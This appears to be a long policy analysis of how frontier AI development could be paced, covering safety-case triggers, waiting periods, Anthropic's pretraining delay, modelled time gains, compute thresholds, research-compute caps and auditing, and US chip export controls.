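*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on triggers. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them to approve. A trigger also does little to prevent theft, since a spy can steal the method for building a dangerous model before the company has used it. Other companies and countries may not believe a developer that promises to stop later, whereas stopping now shows that the developer is serious. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected.

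These are good reasons not to rely on triggers alone, but they don't rule out using a trigger alongside other limits. Westover himself wants people to develop a proper science of risk assessment, which a good trigger would need.

Under a waiting period, a company can finish a new model but can't use it for AI research until some time has passed. Researchers have to use older models in the meantime, which slows recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests that a law could set the wait at 60 to 90 days initially and let an agency lengthen it. The AI Futures Project's best guess in August was nine months. The rule has the most effect if AI greatly speeds up research, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will speed up research that much should expect the rule to slow their work only slightly, so they have less reason to oppose it.

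annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how auditors could enforce a waiting period. The developer gives an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and may use that version only for safety testing until enough days have passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. Training could continue meanwhile. If it had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused improvements would pile up. Under a looser rule that bars a new model only from AI research, auditors would also have to decide which of its uses count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

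The weakest kind is a voluntary delay by one company, because it binds nobody else and the company can end it whenever it likes.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

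Employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* stresses that this is a request to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace now. The 2023 signatories had asked for much more, but most of them were outsiders, whereas the new request came from people who build the models. These employees said that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also spoken that week of discussing the "need" to slow down.

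Amodei published his first essay on the subject in September, persuaded by the faster pace of AI research and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed pacing, in which companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He distinguished this from halting training or technical progress. He wanted the evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but it couldn't deliver the other two alone.

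His second essay, on November 30, went further. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment, security and similar work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model to improve future ones.

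Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some "but far from all" of the lost time.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake. Outsiders can't easily check the training schedule, but the transfer of more than 100 people is harder to dismiss, because it takes effort from capabilities research at any stage of the training cycle. Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other factors could have contributed.

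### How much time the delays gain

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. In the model, the waiting periods gain more time if companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

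| Waiting period | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

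The six-week delay gains so little because it holds up only the training run. Researchers keep testing ideas with smaller models, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November, and may well produce a more capable model. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the November model would have given its researchers in the weeks before the January one was ready.

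The company can also keep improving its existing models through post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that can fully automate AI research. If so, even a much longer halt to pretraining might not stop the company from building one.

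A waiting period slows each round of the research cycle. If each model starts helping with research two weeks late, the next model arrives later and then has to wait too. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could not stop, which would make the total wait 84 days. He called this optimistic because far fewer than six generations may be enough. The total also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, but Gould and Bostock explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their figure is 37 days, less than half as long.

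Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both rely on the same group's modelling. That modelling also recently underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of days. A rule that slows every round of research should gain more than a delay to one training run, even if the model is wrong about how fast the rounds go.

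Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait he proposes as a starting point would add about a third of a year. That is well short of his target, though his proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and he wants other limits too.

Counting days also leaves out some of what Anthropic hopes to achieve. It delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment. If a spy would otherwise have stolen the new model, six weeks of security work could matter far more than two or three days of slower progress. The 14-day wait gives the company practice with a rule that Amodei wants to become law, and Lifland values the wait partly for this reason.

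### What the time is for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment with them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he thinks extra time would be much more useful now. This is a reasonable objection to the timing of the 2023 proposal, but a pause could also have given governments time to prepare laws and inspections, work that doesn't require advanced models.

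The AI Futures Project has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for an international slowdown. One of its co-authors argues that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect guide to its value. Alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, so the value of a slowdown depends heavily on how much of that work AI systems can safely do. It also depends on whether researchers study the right kind of system. If they had spent a long pause studying the AI that came before the transformer, the design behind modern language models, they might have had to throw most of the work away.

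Time also lets developers accept a safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of building a safer system. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people and other AI systems can check for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more efficient, but people couldn't read its reasoning. In a race, a company that kept to readable reasoning could lose to one that didn't. In a slowdown with reliable inspections, all companies could agree to ban the unreadable method and make up for the lost efficiency with more compute. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Without an agreement, few companies could do that and stay competitive.

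The Plan A co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a ten-year slowdown that follows the plan well, 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20% with no slowdown. The crude version imposes harsh limits on compute and makes no exception for safety research, because regulators can't tell it apart from other AI research. In natural log odds, the crude slowdown adds about 1.4 over no slowdown, and managing it well adds another 2.9, about twice as much.

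These figures are one person's judgments about a plan that the same person helped write. They can't be compared directly with Christiano's or Amodei's, because a "great future" requires more than avoiding a takeover. The 95% also applies only if the plan goes well, and another co-author thinks an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or getting significantly worse within ten years. If a breakdown left the world with the 20% chance of a great future it would have had anyway, the good plan would offer about a 58% chance at the outset, and the crude one, with the same chance of breaking down, about 35%. A breakdown could also leave things worse than before.

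Safety research can grow without a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research without cutting its research on more capable models. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point for the same loss of service to customers.

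This result depends on extra compute producing a lot of useful safety research. If that research relies more on human insight, or on experiments that take months, compute is a poor substitute for time. Amodei seems to want some of both, since he is moving staff to safety work and delaying the next model.

### Overhang

The usual objection to pauses is that they create an overhang, meaning unused compute or ideas that pile up during the slowdown and make progress faster when it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would cause a later rush only if somebody suddenly reversed or evaded it and progress could then catch up to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

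Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and every company pauses for one year. If the companies then make up all the lost ground, dangerous AI still arrives in two years, but two years of progress happen in the second year. If they make up only half, dangerous AI arrives six months late, and the same progress takes 18 months after the pause instead of 24. Whether the pause helps depends on which months matter most. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing the last stretch before dangerous AI, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are most useful for safety research. On that view, a one-year pause followed by a rush could be worse than no pause.

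Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. A limit on pretraining lets unused ideas accumulate. If companies instead move compute from research to customers, they can move it back later. A waiting period leaves a finished model idle, but only until the period ends. Unused ideas can also leak, or a rival can steal them, so Larsen and colleagues would like any limit on training to cover research on better training methods too.

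They still support a limit on pretraining alone. An overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time did good, and governments could lift a limit gradually or keep it in place. That is a fair answer for a limit that somebody can enforce for years, but it is less convincing for a short pause with a fixed end date, since every company knows when the race will resume and can prepare for it.

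### The lead, and the will to pause again

A country that slows down alone also uses up some of its lead over the next country. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project's estimate is a little lower, at four to eight months. The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be smaller still. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in early December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October.

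Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, so it misses any stronger ones that American companies haven't released. The figures also describe the gap while all the companies keep improving their models. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. On that estimate, a unilateral American pause could last for months without giving up the lead, but probably not for several years.

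Anthropic's six-week delay is modest by comparison. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in such a close race, but if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gives up only a few days of progress towards dangerous capabilities, so the delay gains very little time but also wastes hardly any of the lead.

A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal the technology behind it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can automate AI research, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing research while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States further ahead when it matters. It adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, though this assumes American officials would notice in time.

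Another worry is that a badly designed pause could use up the political will for a better one later. The Plan A co-author takes this seriously, and thinks a slowdown that comes too early or is poorly run can do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project replies that early action sets a precedent and teaches officials how to run a slowdown. If governments wait until AI can fully automate coding, they may lose interest, or more dangerous systems may arrive before they agree that it can. The failure of the 2023 letter evidently didn't prevent a larger movement three years later, but the letter was only a request, and voters might be less forgiving of an actual pause that cost them money and achieved nothing.

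### Whether to stop now

Amodei gives three reasons for refusing to stop or pause AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Lifland sets out the AI Futures Project's opposite view. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the group thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. It therefore doesn't think the United States should stay paused regardless of what China does, and it shares Amodei's concern about who develops advanced AI first.

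Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would bring great benefits, and a country with a year's lead might just about manage that alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping with the research. No plausible American lead is that long, so getting the time requires slowing China as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risk very small but doesn't really argue for this claim. Lifland can't prove that the work will take many years, either. But if both are guessing, a government that plans for one year and needs ten is in much more trouble than one that makes the opposite mistake, unless the longer pause lets a reckless country take the lead.

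Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes to slow to about 85. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

The commenter who defended Anthropic on StanislavKrym's post replied that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This is right if the others carry on as before. But if Anthropic's stopping might set off an industry-wide slowdown, which would raise the chance of things going well to 90%, then stopping would be the better bet if it were more than two-thirds likely to set one off. Nobody knows how likely that is, and 80% is a flattering estimate for any company to give itself.

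A pause that the US government imposed on every company would avoid this problem at home. The AI Futures Project's case for imposing one now depends heavily on a forecast. In August its members disagreed about whether an immediate, aggressive slowdown would be clearly good or only neutral to slightly good, and their median dates for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. After METR's report in November, all the forecasters expected AI to automate all AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down, and they called a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent. If the recent acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range, governments may have a few more years to prepare a better slowdown than the crude one they could impose today.

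## Limits on computing power

Governments can slow AI development without ordering a pause by limiting the compute that developers use. Some limits apply to a single training run, with different legal rules for models trained using more than a certain number of FLOP. Others would apply to a whole company and cap the share of its compute that goes into research. The European Union and California already have training thresholds, but caps on research compute are still proposals.

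### Training thresholds in law

President Biden introduced the first compute threshold in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump later revoked the order, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. SB 53, a later California law, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

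These laws let developers cross the threshold but require those who do to do things like test the model, report on it and watch for incidents, so the laws slow development only as much as those duties do. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, sets a threshold that no one may cross.

Compute is convenient to regulate. Every developer needs it, can estimate the amount before training starts, and can show an inspector the records afterwards. Rules that apply only above a high compute threshold also spare universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, but its practical abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved quickly. *Training Compute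 Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using a threshold to select which models to test, then using the test results to decide what precautions each model needs.

Lawmakers also have to decide which compute counts toward a threshold. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, which matters more now that so much of a model's ability comes from post-training. If a law ignored post-training, a company could stay under the threshold by moving work there from pretraining.

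As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. It also found that the number of models covered stays fairly stable if the threshold moves with the largest training run, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable.

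### Why a fixed threshold erodes

Raising the threshold has a serious drawback, because the compute needed for any given ability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ FLOP about 2.6 years later.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an older, slower estimate of a doubling every nine months, at which the same hundredfold fall would take five years. But AI is now speeding up the research that produces these gains. If algorithms improved twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, the fall would take 1.3 years.

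Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. Gains that researchers measure on the largest runs may therefore overstate how quickly someone with a hundredth of the compute can catch up.

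Even so, compute thresholds in law are already becoming less effective. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and outsiders had generally guessed too high. Epoch AI's projection relied on such outside estimates, so it may have overstated how many models a 10²⁶ threshold would cover.

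Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models and that relying on it alone had left the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

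At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress, so a legislature would have to keep lowering it or let an agency do so. A regulator who wants to watch only the few largest projects should raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long. McCandlish proposes also looking at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

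### Capping the share that goes to research

A threshold on training runs also leaves most of the research process unrestricted. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80% of all AI progress, and researchers make that progress by running many experiments, most of them far smaller than a final training run. A cap on research compute would limit these experiments too.

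In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that frontier companies be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The companies could keep earning money from their existing models, so this rule would cost them less than one that leaves chips idle.

The group proposes publication because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much research is both. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would then reveal less about its real models. The group would start with a 5% minimum, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum to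 25% once the arrangement produced useful safety work without much progress in capabilities.

Companies could try to evade the 70% rule through their customers. An outside firm might use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back to the company, or the company might train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. It would also give auditors the same access as a senior employee, so they could check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose.

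*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies' use of computing power could be checked. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the code and data involved, and the number of chip-hours. It would convert different chips into a common unit, and people and AI systems would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result.

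Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand companies determined to cheat. A company might, for example, rent chips elsewhere or call capabilities research something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 5% allowance could secretly use 11%, more than double its limit. The same error would matter much less in their own example, where capabilities research gets 20%. A harsh cap therefore needs more accurate auditing than a mild one.

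Some of the raw information is becoming available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and says the company will let outside evaluators monitor them. A cap would also be harder for a government to abuse than a rule based on expert judgments of risk, because every company would get the same percentages and an official who let a friend exceed them would leave evidence.

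### How much a tenfold cut would slow progress

Suppose a government cuts a company's research compute, including training compute, to a tenth of what it was. Progress would probably slow by less than a factor of ten, because better software can replace some of the missing hardware. A simple model shows how much.

Let *E* be the capability of the company's best model, measured by how much training has gone into it. Let *T* be the number of operations that training uses each year, and *S* the software's efficiency, so each year of training adds *TS* to *E*. Capability then grows at the proportional rate *TS*/*E*.

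Software improves through research. Research effort depends on compute with an elasticity *a*, so a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by 10*ᵃ*. New ideas also get harder to find at a rate *b*, so doubling software efficiency makes the next proportional improvement 2*ᵇ* times as hard.

Right after the cut, *T* falls to a tenth of its previous value and capability grows ten times more slowly. But the company still has its old model and its software keeps improving, so capability growth recovers somewhat, until it matches software growth. *N* is the slowdown from then on, comparing the limited company with an unlimited one when their models are equally capable.

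1. The limited company has a tenth of the hardware, but its capability grows only *N* times more slowly. Its software must therefore be 10/*N* times as efficient as the other company's.
2. Its software improves more slowly for two reasons. It has less compute for research, which costs a factor of 10*ᵃ*, and it has already used up more of the easy ideas, which costs a factor of (10/*N*)*ᵇ*.
3. Software and capability grow at the same rate, so *N* = 10*ᵃ* × (10/*N*)*ᵇ*. Solving for *N* gives *N* = 10^((*a* + *b*)/(1 + *b*)).

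If ideas never get harder to find, *b* is 0 and the slowdown is 10*ᵃ*. If they get harder to find very fast, *b* is very large and the slowdown approaches tenfold, because the company can't find enough new ideas to make up for its lost hardware.

A plausible value for *a* comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With *a* at 0.45, the formula gives these slowdowns:

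| How fast ideas get harder (*b*) | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---:|
| 0 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 5.3 times |
| 3 | 7.3 times |
| Very large | 10 times |

Nobody knows the true values, but a published simulation that sampled many possible ones gave a median slowdown of about a factor of 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The median fell to about 5 if the cut in computing power came two years before AI could fully automate coding.

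The slowdown may grow as AI takes over more of the research. Human researchers keep working when a company loses its chips, but AI researchers run on those chips, so the cut also removes some of the labour. If AI did all the work and ran entirely on the company's own compute, the two exponents in Tadepalli's model would add up to 1, and the slowdown would be tenfold whatever the value of *b*.

Actual rules might cut compute by a factor larger or smaller than ten. In Dean and Larsen's example, a limit reduces the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, this cut would make it about 2.5 times slower. The AI Futures Project's rule allows 5% for capabilities research, and the group assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. By the same scaling, a cut from 66%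 to 10% would make progress about 4.3 times slower.

The cap adds much of this time too early. It stretches every stage of development by a similar factor, so the longest stage gains the most time. If the early part of a transition would take twelve months and the final, most dangerous part two months, a sixfold slowdown adds five years to the early part and only ten months to the end. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, which is one reason it prefers limits based on risk if officials can run them well. A government could also tighten the cap as models improve, but it would have to measure their abilities accurately to know when.

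### What happens if compute keeps growing

The sixfold figure compares two companies with constant compute, one at the old level and one at a tenth of it, but actual companies are expanding fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

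A cap on the share of a company's compute used for research lets research compute grow as the total grows. If the total quadruples each year, a company that had to cut its research compute to a tenth would be back at the original amount in about 20 months. To keep research compute down, a government would have to reduce the permitted share every year or cap the absolute amount.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for AI also grew exponentially. In the model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only as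 fast as companies can run experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows half as fast, the model therefore predicts that time horizons will also grow half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. The fit was good, but the trend flattened at the top, and they don't consider the result decisive.

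One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

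These results can't be compared directly with the sixfold figure, since one concerns a sudden cut and the other a lower growth rate. But in the time-horizon model, if compute fell tenfold and then grew as fast as before, every later milestone would eventually be delayed by the time compute takes to grow tenfold, which is again about 20 months at fourfold growth a year. The delay from a lasting limit on growth would instead keep getting longer.

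The main weakness of Whitfill and colleagues' paper is its assumption that a shortage of labour never holds research back. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If such a singularity is possible, the delays described in the paper apply only until it begins.

The evidence from Anthropic can be read either way. METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration suggests that more AI labour can speed up research considerably. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute accounts for some of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on compute would limit one of the main causes of the acceleration.

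### A limit in one country

An American limit would apply to most of the leading companies, but it would gradually shrink their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies halted. If China kept its pace, it would need a little over 14 months if they continued at one-sixth of their old speed, and 20 months if they continued at two-fifths. A halt would therefore leave less time before China catches up than a milder limit would, although American AI would also advance less in that time.

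A sixfold slowdown would stretch an 18-month transition to nine years, far longer than any American lead. The US government acting alone could therefore use only the first part of the slowdown, and would need an agreement with China to get the rest.

A limit on frontier companies also misses much of the compute inside their own countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest does ordinary work such as recommending videos, and its owners may not want to build frontier models. But if a cap covers only named companies, a researcher who wants to run more experiments could move to one that isn't named. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover any company that starts doing frontier research.

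### What remains possible below a limit

Limits on new training don't affect existing models. Their owners can run more copies or give each copy more time to reason, and over a model's life this can take far more compute than training did. Under the 70% rule, outside customers could use a frontier company's models for their own AI research, unless the rule also restricted how they use the models.

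Small training runs remain possible too, and they become more useful as algorithms improve. Training at 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a month, while training at 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,000, few enough to fit in one ordinary building. Chips also get cheaper. In an older forecast, the think tank CNAS projected that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall a thousandfold in five years, for example from $1 billion to $1 million.

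Kaplan's disclosure made this worry more pressing. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, especially since the figures include post-training. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, a covert project needs fewer chips. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan intends.

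Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covers *most* of its 2026 models, and Nesov guesses that the most capable ones used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He roughly estimates that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that better methods have since made training about three times as efficient. If so, matching that model would now take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and surpassing it would take more.

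If Nesov is right, a ceiling at 10²⁵ would for now stop anyone from training a new frontier model from scratch. But if efficiency grew sixfold each year, developers could train a model as capable as today's best under that ceiling after about 15 months. An agreement can make a ceiling last longer by restricting research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would, or by lowering the ceiling on a schedule. Each time the ceiling is lowered, though, inspectors have to keep track of more and smaller groups of chips.

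## Controls on chips

Enforcing a compute limit requires knowing where the chips are, and tracking them is feasible only because so few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the most advanced kind. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, much of it from South Korea. A few governments could therefore restrict nearly the whole supply by regulating a few companies.

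Frontier developers also need tens of thousands of these chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so their orders are hard to hide. Governments can use this in several ways, such as restricting who may buy the chips or having an off switch built into them.

### American export controls

Export controls are the weakest of these measures and the only one that governments already use widely. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The first rules banned Nvidia's H100, and a second round a year later banned the H800, a version made for Chinese buyers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting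 GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The US now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Officials confirmed this only on May 31, 2026. Before that, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, through foreign subsidiaries without a licence. Trump administration officials dispute that this gap existed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still approves some sales to China of the H200, one generation behind Blackwell.

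Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with significant compute. It exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because American officials think chips sold there are especially likely to end up elsewhere.

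Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could finish a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months, but would need eleven years for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule makes it hard to train a frontier model from scratch on rented chips, but still allows a good deal of research.

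Congress may tighten these controls. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defense bill text released on December 8 would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months, require businesses to track their chips, and press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

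### Smuggling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up.

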